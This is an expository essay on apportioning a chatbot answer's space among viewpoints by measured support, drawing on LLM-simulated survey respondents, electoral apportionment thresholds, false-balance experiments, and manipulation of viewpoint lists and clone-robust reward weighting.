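Simulated respondents are attractive because they can answer questions that no survey has included. They are hard to test, since a model may repeat published results from its training data. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, avoided this problem by registering their predictions before the survey. They simulated each of the 1,271 people who had answered a 2025 survey in the Baltimore area by giving GPT-4.1 the person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. The simulations then answered 22 questions that were new in the 2026 survey, which 1,161 residents completed.

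The simulations predicted fairly well which questions would get high or low answers. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the real averages (1 would mean the same order), compared with about 0.2 for two simple statistical methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in a question's average was 0.06, and 14 of the 22 predictions were within 0.10 of the real average.

Some errors were much larger. The simulations predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past 24 hours, but the real figure was 37.5%. On a contested opinion, the same error would give one side six of an answer's ten points instead of four.

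Simulated people also agreed with each other too much. The average variance of their answers was 0.06, compared with 0.10 among real residents. This is a serious weakness for proportional answers because the simulation probably understates support for unusual views.

The predicted differences between conservatives and liberals barely matched the real ones, with a rank correlation of 0.08. But most of the questions were about everyday local matters, on which the two groups hardly differ, and even the differences measured in two random halves of the real sample had a correlation of only 0.35. The result is therefore weak evidence about how simulations would do on divisive political questions. Training the model on the 2024 survey raised the correlation to 0.54, though training it on the 2025 survey hardly helped.

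*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures errors in a way that is easier to translate into slots. Its measure is the total variation distance,

$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted share for answer $i$ and $q_i$ the real one. It equals the fraction of support that the prediction assigns to the wrong answers. The system scored 0.061 on opinion surveys, so in a ten-point answer about 0.6 of a slot would be in the wrong place before rounding. It also predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time.

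On one set of held-out questions, its score was 0.045, compared with 0.051 for a statistical model and 0.056 for using the national figure. This is a small improvement over much simpler methods. An error of around 5 percentage points is acceptable for a view held by 60% of people, but it could double the apparent support for a view held by 5%, or reduce it to zero.

Other researchers doubt that simulated samples belong in survey research at all. Bafna and colleagues cite 2026 work by the Pew Research Center for this position and for the finding that simulations represent some political groups less well than others. Bafna and colleagues themselves recommend using simulations to choose survey questions and real people for the estimates.

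A chatbot could follow the same principle by using real surveys where they exist and labelling simulated figures as rough estimates. Simulations seem accurate enough to distinguish an even split from a large majority on many questions, but not to decide whether a viewpoint with little support deserves the last slot.

### Strong feelings and no opinion

Even an accurate survey leaves out how much people care. Suppose 60% of people mildly favour a plan and 40% strongly oppose it. Counting people gives a 6–4 split. If each strong opinion counts three times as much as a mild one, the view in favour has 60 units of support and the view against has 120, and the split becomes 3–7.

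Someone has to choose the factor of three, and there is no agreed way to compare how strongly two people feel. Respondents would also have a reason to exaggerate. Kraiczy and colleagues avoid the problem in most of their theory by assuming that everyone's favourite answer has the same top rating of 1. A person who barely cares therefore has as much claim to a satisfying answer as someone whose life depends on the outcome. This is probably the safest choice for the allocation. The answer can still mention that opponents feel more strongly, which tells the reader more than giving the opponents' view a few extra bullet points would.

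People with no opinion cause a different problem. Suppose 48% are in favour, 32% are against and 20% don't know. In a ten-point answer, leaving out the last group gives a 6–4 split, while treating it as a viewpoint gives 5–3–2. But there would be no argument to put in the two points for "don't know".

It is usually better to divide the slots among people who have a view and state the size of the undecided group in a sentence. This becomes misleading when very few people have a view. If 12% are in favour, 8% are against and 80% don't know, the split is again 6–4, but it describes only a fifth of the population. For a question like that, reliable sources may be a better guide than a survey.

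### When answers change opinions

Measured support can also change because people read the model's answers. The effect depends on how the answers divide their space. In a simple model, a fraction $c$ of people reconsider in each round and adopt a viewpoint with a probability equal to its share of the answer. If $p$ is a viewpoint's support and $f(p)$ its share of the answer, then its support in the next round is

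$$p' = (1-c)\,p + c\,f(p)$$

When answers are exactly proportional, $f(p)$ equals $p$ and support doesn't change. The table shows how support changes for a view that starts at 60%, with one person in ten reconsidering each round.

| How answers treat two opposing views | Support after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| In proportion to support | 60% |
| Equal space for both | 53% |
| Only the majority view | 86% |

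Rounding can also reduce support for small viewpoints. A viewpoint with 3% support gets no slot in most ten-point answers, so in this model it falls to about 1% after ten rounds. A lottery that gives it a slot in 30% of answers would keep it at 3% on average.

Real people are less passive than those in the model. They hear other sources, and some react against what they read, so the figures show only the direction of the effect. The model also overstates the benefits of proportionality, because answers that leave the overall balance of opinion unchanged preserve mistakes as well as good ideas. This is another reason to use evidence rather than popularity for factual claims.

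*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies such feedback with simple mathematical models. The risks it examines include normative mode collapse, in which a variety of norms shrinks to a few, and value lock-in, in which values fail to adapt after a sudden change in society. The paper presents the models as a quick way to find which design choices matter, and the direction of their effects, before researchers run simulations that need more resources.

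Lock-in is a particular concern if support comes from simulated people. Their profiles date from when the developer collected the data, so the simulated people may keep reporting an old majority after real people have changed their minds. Frequency in training data can change even when people's views haven't, because text that models write can end up in the data for later models. The *Technohybridism* paper argues that model outputs acquire authority as norms only when people take them up, evaluate them and correct them. A count of documents doesn't show whether people have done so.

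New surveys of real people avoid both problems, but they can't distinguish opinions people formed independently from those they took from a chatbot. A developer could compare people who use chatbots heavily with similar people who don't, or keep survey results from before the system was introduced. If the heavy users' opinions move closer to the chatbot's answers than the other group's do, the support figures partly reflect the chatbot's influence.

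## Should a viewpoint need a minimum of support to appear?

A short answer excludes small viewpoints even if nobody sets a minimum. In the running example, with support of 47, 27, 16, 7 and 3, D'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder all leave the last viewpoint out of a ten-point answer. The natural threshold is the support a viewpoint needs to win one of the limited slots. A developer can add an explicit threshold, but has little reason to in a ten-point answer. The natural threshold is already about as high as the strictest minimums in national elections, and popularity is a poor test for several kinds of small viewpoint.

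### How much support wins a slot

The natural threshold is a range because it depends partly on how the other viewpoints divide their support. Taagepera (1998), in *Nationwide inclusion and exclusion thresholds of representation*, describes the two ends of this range for a party seeking its first seat. The party cannot win a seat, even with the best luck, if its support is below the inclusion threshold, and it is certain to win one once its support exceeds the exclusion threshold.

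Under D'Hondt with ten slots and five viewpoints, a viewpoint needs between 7.1% and 9.1% of the support to win its first slot, depending on how the rest is divided among its four rivals. Let $v$ be the support it needs. In the luckiest case, the rivals have nine slots between them and each narrowly misses another. A rival with $s$ slots can have up to $(s+1)v$ support without taking the last slot, so the four together can have up to $13v$. Adding the small viewpoint's own support makes the total $14v$, so $v$ is 1/14, or 7.1%. In the unluckiest case, the rivals fill all ten slots with as little support as possible, which is $10v$. The total is then $11v$, so $v$ is 1/11, or 9.1%.

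Under the largest remainder method, with ten slots and five viewpoints, a viewpoint can win a slot with about 2% of the support. This happens when only one slot is left over and all five remainders are almost equal. They add up to one slot, so each is about 0.2. If four slots are left over, the remainders add up to four, and a viewpoint with just under 0.8 of a slot, or 8% of the support, can come last and get nothing.

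Lijphart and Gibberd (1977), in *Thresholds and Payoffs in List Systems of Proportional Representation*, proposed formulas for these limits, and *Aggregated Threshold Functions*, a thesis on electoral systems, sets out general versions. For $M$ slots and $p$ viewpoints they come to:

| Method | Lowest share that can win a slot | Share above which a slot is certain |
|---|---|---|
| D'Hondt | $1/(M+p-1)$ | $1/(M+1)$ |
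| Sainte-Laguë | $1/(2M+p-2)$ | $1/(2M-p+2)$ |
| Largest remainder | $1/(pM)$ | $(p-1)/(pM)$ |

The last column holds for up to $M+1$ viewpoints, where $M$ is the number of slots. With more viewpoints, the certain share is $1/(M+1)$ under all three methods, because $M+1$ equally popular viewpoints can't all fit into $M$ slots. *Thresholds quantifying proportionality criteria for election methods* gives the same figure when the number of parties is unknown.

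With five viewpoints, the natural thresholds are:

| Slots | D'Hondt | Sainte-Laguë | Largest remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.3–25% | 11.1–25% | 6.7–25% |
| 10 | 7.1–9.1% | 4.3–5.9% | 2.0–8.0% |
| 20 | 4.2–4.8% | 2.3–2.7% | 1.0–4.0% |

The wide range for largest remainder can produce odd results. If support is 41.9%, 31.9%, 11.9%, 11.9% and 2.4%, the 2.4% viewpoint gets one of ten slots. If support is 38.1%, 28%, 18%, 8% and 7.9%, the 7.9% viewpoint gets none. Sainte-Laguë would do the opposite in both cases. It has the narrowest range for ten slots and is much more favorable to small viewpoints than D'Hondt, so it is probably the best of the three if a developer wants small viewpoints to appear predictably.

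### What a written minimum adds

In the running example, a 5% bar changes nothing under Sainte-Laguë, because the only viewpoint below it had no slot anyway. An 8% bar also removes D, which has 7%. D's slot goes to A, the most popular viewpoint, which has the next highest quotient, and the result changes from 4–3–2–1–0 to 5–3–2–0–0. The Gallagher index is 6.8 both before and after, so a developer who tracked only that index wouldn't notice the change.

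A fixed minimum matters more as answers get longer, because each added point lowers the natural threshold. Under Sainte-Laguë, the 3% viewpoint appears once the answer has 17 or 18 points, depending on a tie-break. A 5% minimum would exclude it even from a 50-point answer, where its exact share would be 1.5 points.

A minimum can also exclude the views of most people surveyed. Suppose one viewpoint has 40% support and twelve others have 5% each. With an 8% minimum, the 40% viewpoint gets all ten points in the answer. Without a minimum, Sainte-Laguë gives it four and leaves six for the others.

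Survey error makes a minimum threshold hard to apply. In a sample of 1,000 people, a viewpoint measured at 7% has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, so its true support could be above or below an 8% threshold. Publishing the threshold also gives people a reason to inflate support for their viewpoint until it qualifies.

Some Scandinavian elections have used a gentler barrier, the first divisor of 1.4 in modified Sainte-Laguë. With ten slots and five viewpoints, this divisor raises the natural threshold from 4.3–5.9% to 5.7–8.0%. Unlike a fixed bar, the natural threshold still falls as the number of slots grows. Laakso (1979), in *The Maximum Distortion and the Problem of the First Divisor*, found no theoretical reason to choose 1.4 over 1.3 or 1.5 and attributed the number to political circumstances. Sweden has used 1.2 since 2018.

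### Thresholds and wasted votes in elections

Electoral thresholds are usually meant to limit the number of parties in parliament, which makes it easier to form a government. Kaminski (2026) writes in *Proportional representation primer* that lower barriers let in more parties and waste fewer votes, but make coalition negotiations more common. A chatbot has no coalition to form, so this reason doesn't apply to it.

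*Empirical threshold of representation* (Taagepera, 1989) estimated the share of the national vote at which a small party has an even chance of winning its first seat. The median across 23 electoral systems was 1%, ranging from 0.1% in post-war Italy to 8% in New Zealand. West Germany's legal minimum of 5% was about 50 times the threshold that the size of its parliament alone would have created. Under Sainte-Laguë, a ten-point answer has a threshold close to 5% even without a set minimum, and a three-point answer has a higher threshold than any of the 23 electoral systems.

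A threshold can make it harder for small parties to win seats without much effect on overall proportionality, as in Denmark. After 1950, Denmark replaced D'Hondt with modified Sainte-Laguë and added a legal threshold. The vote share that gave a party an even chance of winning a seat rose from 0.8% to 2.0%, while the average deviation between votes and seats rose only from 2.2% to 2.9%.

Votes for parties that win no seats are usually called wasted. The later Taagepera paper lists the largest national vote share that failed to win any seat in each system, and the smallest that succeeded:

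| Elections | Average seats per district | Largest share without a seat | Smallest share with a seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1890–1987 | 1 | 12.3% | 1.0% |
| Norway, 1921–49 | 7.5 | 5.8% | 0.55% |
| Spain, 1977–86 | 6.7 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Finland, 1907–87 | 13.3 | 2.2% | 0.4% |

Each figure for failure covers only one party, so the total number of wasted votes in that election may have been higher. In New Zealand, about one voter in eight chose a party that won no seats.

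The gap between the last two columns comes largely from geography. A party whose voters live close together can win a seat with 1% of the national vote, even when a party with 5% wins none because its voters are spread out. In the United Kingdom, a party won a seat with only 0.13% of the national vote. A chatbot that relies on one national survey has no districts, so a small group can't gain representation by being concentrated in one area, as it can in elections.

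### What happens when a fringe view gets equal space

The main argument for a minimum is the risk of false balance. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether people misjudge how far experts agree when they see one comment from each side, even if they also see the exact numbers.

In an experiment by Koehler, 393 Americans each read one of four statements about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some participants also read a comment from an economist who agreed and another from one who disagreed. The panel was nearly unanimous on two of the statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel economy rules, and 2% disagreed. The panel was split on the other two statements, which were about robots and the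 minimum wage.

The pair of comments made people see less agreement on the near-unanimous statements and made them less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy. It had little effect on the statements where economists were divided. The order of the numbers and the comments did not affect how much agreement people saw.

Three experiments on film reviews gave similar results. Participants saw how many critics had given each film a good, mixed or bad review, and estimated its overall score. Some also read an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst. The effect of the excerpts was largest when participants had to rate each one. They estimated well-reviewed films at 84 out of 100 on average, while people who saw only the numbers estimated 89. Estimates for mediocre films hardly changed.

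These effects are modest, but everyone in the experiments saw exact figures, which most readers of an article or a chatbot's answer don't. Participants also had no strong prior opinion on the films, and probably little opinion on the economics.

A proportional list would avoid Koehler's one-against-one pairing. If only the economists who took a side on the carbon tax counted, all three apportionment rules would give the majority all ten points. Guaranteeing every view a place would give the dissenter one point and the majority nine. Koehler suggests that showing comments in proportion to how common they are among experts might reduce the distortion, but leaves testing this to future research.

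### Does outnumbering the fringe help?

*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) comes close to that test. In three experiments, 887 people, mostly German university students, watched a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. The panel had either three supporters of the scientific consensus and three deniers, or five supporters and one denier. Before and after the debate, participants reported their attitude to the vaccine and whether they would get it.

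The debate made people less favourable to vaccination in all three experiments. There was no reliable evidence that the five-to-one panel reduced this effect. The first experiment, with 101 people, suggested that it might help if a supporter answered the denier, but the two larger ones did not confirm this.

This is a warning for proportional answers, since readers may not infer that one side has more support just because it has more bullet points. But the experiments varied the number of people on each side, not how much each side said. In the first two, only one person on each side could speak. In the third, everyone spoke, but Schmid and colleagues divided the same arguments among them. A chatbot that gives one side nine points would normally add arguments too, which could have a stronger effect.

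Two other measures did reduce the damage. One was having a supporter of vaccination rebut the denier's claims, and the other was giving participants a short explanation of false balance beforehand. In the last experiment, the explanation protected participants' intentions and their confidence in the vaccine, but not clearly their general attitude. In both experiments that tested the explanation, the rebuttal had at least twice as large an effect on every outcome. For a chatbot, this suggests that saying why a false claim is wrong matters more than how many slots the claim gets.

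### Do statements about the weight of evidence work?

Another option is to present both sides and say which one the evidence favours. Koehler notes that the BBC and the US broadcaster NPR have similar guidelines. The results of including such a statement depend on its purpose.

In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimate of how far experts agree, even when a mainstream view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. A statement afterwards about the weight of evidence countered this effect. Rapp said that if you remind people of the consensus, "they take that up and they use it" (Northwestern University, 2022).

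Koehler is less optimistic, and in the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* calls such reporting "an imperfect remedy". The two results are compatible, because Imundo and Rapp tested the effect of adding a statement, while Koehler gave everyone the numbers and measured the distortion that remained. A statement therefore seems to correct much of the problem, but an opposing comment next to it can still distort people's impression of what experts think.

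It may also change what people think experts believe without changing their own beliefs. Rode et al. (2021) find good support for the claim that messages about scientific consensus raise people's estimates of that consensus, but less clear effects on other attitudes to climate change. The effect on perceived consensus matters more for a chatbot that is meant to describe the state of opinion. All of this evidence comes from comments, articles and staged debates, so the effects could be larger or smaller in a conversation with a chatbot.

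### Four kinds of small viewpoint

The false-balance experiments are about claims that conflict with expert opinion. A minimum level of support would also exclude viewpoints that have few supporters but nothing wrong with them.

The case for excluding viewpoints is strongest for false factual claims, but popularity is the wrong way to identify them. The claim that genetically modified food is unsafe had 60% support in the earlier example, despite strong evidence against it, and would meet any minimum a developer is likely to set. The minimum would exclude a false claim that 3% of people believe but keep the false claims that mislead the most people.

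The number of people who hold a minority moral or religious position is a sensible guide to how much space it should get, but a much weaker reason for leaving it out. Suppose 3% of people object to organ donation on religious grounds. A list of ten points that omits their view could give a nurse or a grieving relative the impression that nobody objects. No evidence shows that the 3% are mistaken in the way that evidence can refute a claim about vaccines. Some unpopular moral positions are abhorrent, but requiring a minimum level of support excludes them only while they stay unpopular.

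New scientific hypotheses start with few supporters. If four out of 200 specialists accept a new explanation for a disease, its 2% support wins none of ten slots under D'Hondt or Sainte-Laguë when there are five viewpoints. Most new hypotheses turn out to be wrong, so leaving the explanation out is often good for a patient who wants treatment advice. But it is bad for a student who asks what researchers are debating, and it would be bad for anyone if the four specialists had strong new data that the other 196 had not yet read.

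A minimum level of support most clearly goes wrong when it excludes a small group that a decision affects. Suppose a city wants to remove the kerbs from a shopping street. Most residents like how the street would look, but blind residents, who make up 1% of the adults, object because they use the kerb to find their way. With ten slots and five viewpoints, 1% support can't win a slot under any of the three rules. Yet their objection is probably the most useful thing an answer could tell someone who has to decide, because the other 99% may never have thought of it. Counting support separately among the people most affected would get the objection included, much as electoral districts help local parties win seats.

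A popularity threshold therefore leads to the worst errors with affected groups and new hypotheses. For moral minorities, the level of support is relevant, but excluding their views entirely is too harsh. The threshold sometimes correctly excludes false claims, but only because they are unpopular.

### Alternatives to silence

The simplest alternative is to guarantee every viewpoint a brief mention. If that mention takes a whole slot, another viewpoint loses one. In the running example, reserving the tenth point for the 3% viewpoint leaves nine for Sainte-Laguë to distribute, which gives 4–3–1–1. The 16% viewpoint loses its second point, and a view held by 3% of people takes up 10% of the list.

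A one-sentence mention takes little space. Three percent of a 300-word answer is nine words, which is enough to say "A few people object to this on religious grounds" but not to argue the case. A brief mention suits moral minorities and affected groups well, although an affected group may need another sentence to explain why the decision matters to it. It is riskier for false claims, because in Imundo and Rapp's experiments a contrarian view did damage even when paired with a mainstream one. If a chatbot mentions a false claim at all, it should say in the same place why the claim is wrong. Schmid and colleagues argue that the problem with false balance in journalism is the weight an unscientific view receives, not the fact that it is mentioned.

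A label can give the level of support, such as "about 3% of adults hold this view", so that readers don't assume one bullet point out of ten represents 10% of people. On a factual question, the label should describe the evidence instead, since "60% of people believe this" could make a false claim more persuasive. Koehler's results suggest that a label may not fully offset a vivid comment, so a view with very little support should get less text as well as a label.

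The chatbot could also leave small viewpoints out of the first answer and provide them on request, which Sainte-Laguë allows without removing any points. But people can only ask for what they suspect is missing. A note such as "Three less common views are not listed here" would tell them that other views exist, without including any arguments for them. An affected group's objection shouldn't depend on a request, because a reader who doesn't know about the problem has no reason to ask.

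A minimum standard of evidence would remove false claims however popular they are, which a minimum number of supporters can't do. The standard needs to separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that researchers have barely tested, or it would exclude new hypotheses much as a popularity requirement does. A developer could exclude only claims that strong evidence contradicts, and label untested ones as untested. The standard also has to apply only to the factual part of a viewpoint. Someone may oppose a vaccine mandate because of a false belief about side effects or because they think the state shouldn't compel medical treatment, and only the first reason can fail a test of evidence.

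## How could the allocation be manipulated?

A proportional answer depends on a list of viewpoints and a support figure for each one, and a manipulator can change either. The list is usually easier to change. In the running example, with support of 47, 27, 16, 7 and 3 and ten slots, someone who redraws the list can give viewpoint A more slots, or none, without changing anyone's opinion.

### Splitting a viewpoint

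Suppose a developer who favours A lists it as six factions with equal support, 7.83% each. A's total rises from four slots to six under Sainte-Laguë and from five to six under largest remainder, but stays at five under D'Hondt. Dividing A further eventually backfires:

| Total slots for A | One viewpoint | 6 factions | 11 factions | 16 factions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Hondt | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sainte-Laguë | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
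| Largest remainder | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Splitting into six factions gains A slots under Sainte-Laguë because the method rounds to the nearest whole number. With a common divisor of 11, A as a single viewpoint is worth 4.27 slots, which rounds down to four, while each faction is worth 0.71 slots, which rounds up to one. B and C lose a slot each. Under largest remainder, each faction has a remainder of 0.78, larger than any other viewpoint's, so each of the six gets one of the seven leftover slots. D'Hondt rounds down, so small factions get no such bonus. B and C together have five quotients above each faction's 7.83, which leaves five slots for the six factions.

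The factions need about equal support. If one has 27% support and the other five have 4% each, A gets four slots under both Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder. Under largest remainder, that is one fewer than it had as a single viewpoint.

An opponent of A could use the same technique to remove it. If A is split into eleven equal factions, D'Hondt gives six slots to B, three to C and one to D, so a viewpoint held by 47% of people doesn't appear. Largest remainder is the hardest of the three methods to abuse in this way, because the other viewpoints can fill at most seven slots, which always leaves A with at least three.

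### Merging viewpoints

Merging viewpoints can gain a slot under D'Hondt. Neither D nor E wins a slot alone, but together they have 10% and win one, and C loses its second slot. Under Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder, D already has a slot, and merging it with E doesn't add another.

Two viewpoints never lose slots by merging under D'Hondt. At any common divisor, rounding down the sum of two numbers gives the same total as rounding each down separately, or one more. With the divisor at 7.9, D is worth 0.89 slots and E 0.38. Separately, both round down to zero, but their sum of 1.27 rounds down to one. The answer then has one slot too many, so the divisor must rise until some viewpoint loses a slot. Even if the merged viewpoint loses that slot, it still has as many as its two parts had before.

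*Stability, Coalitions, and Schisms in Proportional Representation Systems* (Balinski and Young, 1977) says a method encourages coalitions if a merged party gets at least as many seats as its parts did, and encourages schisms if it gets at most as many. The paper reports that D'Hondt, the only divisor method that never falls below quota, encourages coalitions, while Adams' method, the only one that never exceeds quota, encourages schisms. In the running example, Adams' method gives viewpoint A six slots instead of four when a developer lists it as six factions.

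Both Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder are stable, which means that a merger of two parties changes their joint total by at most one seat. This limit applies to each merger separately. Undoing the six-way split of A would take five mergers, so stability alone allows a change of up to five slots.

Janson also gives the average gain from a merger. For two parties with shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ under a divisor method with rounding point $r$, it is

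$$\left(r-\tfrac12\right)(1-p_i-p_j) \text{ seats}$$

For D and E under D'Hondt, this comes to 0.45 slots. Under Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder the average is zero, which protects against people who redraw the list blindly, but someone who knows the support figures and the length of the answer can still try several lists and keep the best one.

In a country with many districts, these gains add up. Three Polish opposition parties ran separately under D'Hondt in 2023 and won 157, 65 and 26 seats. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) calculates that a joint list would have won them 160, 72 and 33 seats, 17 more in total, if all their voters had accepted it.

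Balinski and Young consider it usually desirable for a parliament that parties have an incentive to merge. That incentive has little benefit for a list of ideas. Two small parties with a joint list can agree on a programme, but a bullet point that covers both D and E may describe neither properly.

### Split lists in Hong Kong

Politicians in Hong Kong learned to exploit the largest remainder method, which the city used with the Hare quota from 1998 to fill the directly elected seats in its legislature. *Electoral Formula and Fragmentation in Hong Kong* (2017) compares winning a seat with a full quota to paying the retail price, and winning one with a remainder to buying wholesale. A party that expects two seats can often win them with fewer votes by running two lists that each win a seat on a remainder.

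In 2000, the Democratic Party ran two lists in one district and three in another. By 2012, the largest pro-Beijing party, the DAB, was running more than one list in three districts. Wei (2017) finds in *The Strategic Coordination under Quasi-SNTV* that both parties could win more seats with several lists than with one, provided they could control how their voters divided among the lists. The South China Morning Post's *Electoral system confuses voters* also reports that the Democrats succeeded with split lists in 2008 and the DAB at the following election.

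In the first three elections, about half the seats of the two main camps went to lists with a full quota. In 2012, three of 34 did. The largest party's share of the vote fell from 43% in 1998 to 17% in 2016. New parties and real disagreements also divided both camps, so strategy doesn't explain all of this. But when *Electoral Formula and Fragmentation in Hong Kong* recalculated the results with D'Hondt, larger parties received larger bonuses, which would have reversed the incentive to split.

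Janson's formula, which gives an average of zero, describes parliaments with many seats. Each Hong Kong district had about seven, and the parties could plan their lists around the quota, so these results do not necessarily contradict his. A ten-point answer is much closer to a Hong Kong district than to a large parliament. If supporters of every viewpoint kept pressing for finer distinctions, almost every entry would get one slot or none, and a viewpoint's share would depend on how many entries it had.

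People can also choose an allocation rule for strategic reasons. Lau Siu-kai, who helped plan Hong Kong's electoral system, wrote that Beijing wanted to impede the growth of local parties, particularly pro-democratic ones. A developer who knows roughly how opinion divides could similarly pick the rule that favors a preferred viewpoint.

### Inflating support

A manipulator can also add supporters, for example by getting fake respondents into a survey. Adding three supporters for E raises its count from 3 to 6 and the total to 103. This wins E a slot under Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder but not under D'Hondt. The table shows the fewest extra supporters E or A needs to win one more slot without a tie-break.

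| Method | Extra supporters for E | Extra supporters for A |
|---|---|---|
| D'Hondt | 6 | 2 |
| Sainte-Laguë | 3 | 2 |
| Largest remainder | 3 | 16 |

The number of people needed to gain a viewpoint another slot depends mostly on how close it already is to that slot. A narrowly misses another slot under both divisor methods, so two people are enough. Largest remainder has already rounded A's share of 4.7 up to five, so a sixth slot is far away. E needs more supporters under D'Hondt because that method has a higher natural threshold.

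Changing existing answers can require even fewer people than adding new ones. In a survey of 1,000 people with the same proportions, A gains a sixth slot under D'Hondt if three respondents switch from C to A, because C is the viewpoint that A has to overtake. Eleven would have to switch if they came from B or E.

### Strategic campaigns

*How to Tamper with a Parliament* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of targeting in elections. In its model, a campaigner can change a limited number of votes and wants a chosen party to get at least a certain number of seats. In a destructive version, the campaigner wants to keep a party at or below a certain number. The model doesn't distinguish bribery from persuasion, so it also describes an ordinary campaign.

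For a single district, they give algorithms that solve both versions quickly under D'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder. Under divisor methods, it is always best to move as many votes as the budget allows to the chosen party, so the only question is which rivals to take them from. With several districts, reaching a target number of seats is still easy to plan, but making a party the largest in parliament is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers chatbots little protection, because a ten-point answer resembles a single district, and with five viewpoints a laptop could try the options.

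Bredereck and colleagues used six real elections, all under D'Hondt, to compare the best campaign with three simple ones, which took votes from the strongest rival, from the weakest, or from all rivals in proportion to their size. To gain a seat, the simple campaigns often needed between 1.2 and 3 times as many votes as the best campaign. For the largest party in the 2023 Dutch election, they needed between 5.0 and 6.6 times as many. But the best campaign requires exact vote counts, which nobody has before an election.

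Explicit thresholds made some campaigns far more effective. Bredereck and colleagues let the campaigner change 0.25% of votes and recalculated three elections with many different thresholds. At most thresholds, the largest party gained about as much as one would expect from so few votes. At a few, it gained much more:

| Election | Votes changed | Largest gain in seats |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands 2023 | about 26,000 | 5 of 150 |
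| Austria 2019 | about 12,000 | 8 of 183 |
| Israel 2022 | about 12,000 | 15 of 120 |

The peaks mainly occurred where a smaller party was just above the threshold. The campaign pushed that party below it, which freed all its seats at once. In the destructive version, the best targets were parties just below the threshold, because lifting one over it takes seats away from the other parties.

The running example has the same weakness. Suppose a developer using Sainte-Laguë sets a minimum of 7%, which D just meets. If one of D's seven supporters switches to E, D drops out and its slot goes to A, even though A gained no supporters. This adds to the previous section's arguments against a written minimum.

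Bredereck and colleagues also propose letting people whose party misses the threshold transfer their vote to a party that passed it. Planning a campaign then becomes NP-hard even in a single district. A survey could do this by asking for a second choice, but the main benefit would probably be that fewer respondents are ignored, since the planning problem would still be small enough to solve by trial and error.

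The number of districts also matters. Merging districts until only a quarter remained raised the number of votes needed for manipulation, in some cases to more than 3.5 times as many for winning a majority and almost 6 times as many for halving a party's seats. A chatbot that runs a separate allocation for each question is more like a country with thousands of tiny districts, so a campaigner could concentrate on the questions where few votes are needed to gain a slot.

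### Who draws up the list

No register of viewpoints exists, so whoever writes the list decides whether support for a higher minimum wage is one viewpoint or several, such as a national rise, regional rates and a link to prices. In an election, parties register under a name, so a hostile government can't list the Social Democrats as five parties on the ballot paper.

The author can also use that power against viewpoints they dislike. Under D'Hondt, listing B as five variants with 5.4% each removes all three of its slots, and A rises from five to seven. Under Sainte-Laguë, the same list would raise B from three slots to four. An author who knows the rule can therefore split opponents under D'Hondt and allies under Sainte-Laguë.

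Whoever writes a list of ideas also avoids the main difficulty that Hong Kong's parties faced. A party has to persuade its voters to spread themselves evenly over its lists, while the person listing ideas only has to decide where one idea ends and the next begins, and can do so after seeing the survey results.

The allocation can be skewed without bad intentions. A survey writer who knows one side of a debate well will probably distinguish more positions on that side. A clustering program has a setting that determines how many groups it finds, and a language model may produce a different list when a user words the question differently. Each of these changes how the slots are divided, and a reader who sees only the finished answer can't tell why.

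### Methods that resist duplicates

Training on human feedback has a similar problem with duplicates. Language models write many of the answers that raters compare, and Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies arise naturally in generated text. Adding more near-copies of an answer can change the total probability that the trained model gives to the whole group.

The reason is that the usual reward model ranks answers by Borda score, or average win rate against the other answers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer X to Y, 70% prefer X to Z, and 85% prefer Y to Z. X averages 65% and Y averages 62.5%, so X ranks first. Adding a copy of Z counts Y's large advantage over Z twice, which raises Y's average to 70% and X's only to 66.7%. Y now ranks first, although no rater's preferences have changed.

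Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer very similar to an existing one barely changes any reward. They prove that the standard method fails this test and propose one that passes. Their method places every answer on a map where similar texts lie close together. An answer's weight is the fraction of the map that is closer to it than to any other answer, so near-copies share one region.

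Their illustration uses a square map with answers in three corners, and then adds a near-copy of the answer at (1, 1):

| Position of answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The two similar answers have a joint weight of 0.42, only a little more than the original had alone. In the example with X, Y and Z, Z and its copy would share Z's weight, and X would stay in first place.

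Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but adding near-copies to the data put art first. With the weighted method, adding near-copies hardly changed the rewards. This is one constructed case with simulated raters, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

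The table also shows a flaw in the weights. The near-copy takes almost all of the original's weight. An exact copy would have split that weight evenly with the original, but a copy only 0.01 away would leave the original with 0.0025. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) criticises this sudden jump and proposes weights that treat near-copies alike. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) calculates how much weight each entry shares with each of its neighbours under such a scheme, and shows that the amount shared with any one copy shrinks as the number of copies grows. The jump does little harm if only the combined weight of the original and its copy matters. But if a chatbot quoted whichever wording had the most weight, someone could displace a well-argued statement with a slightly altered version of it.

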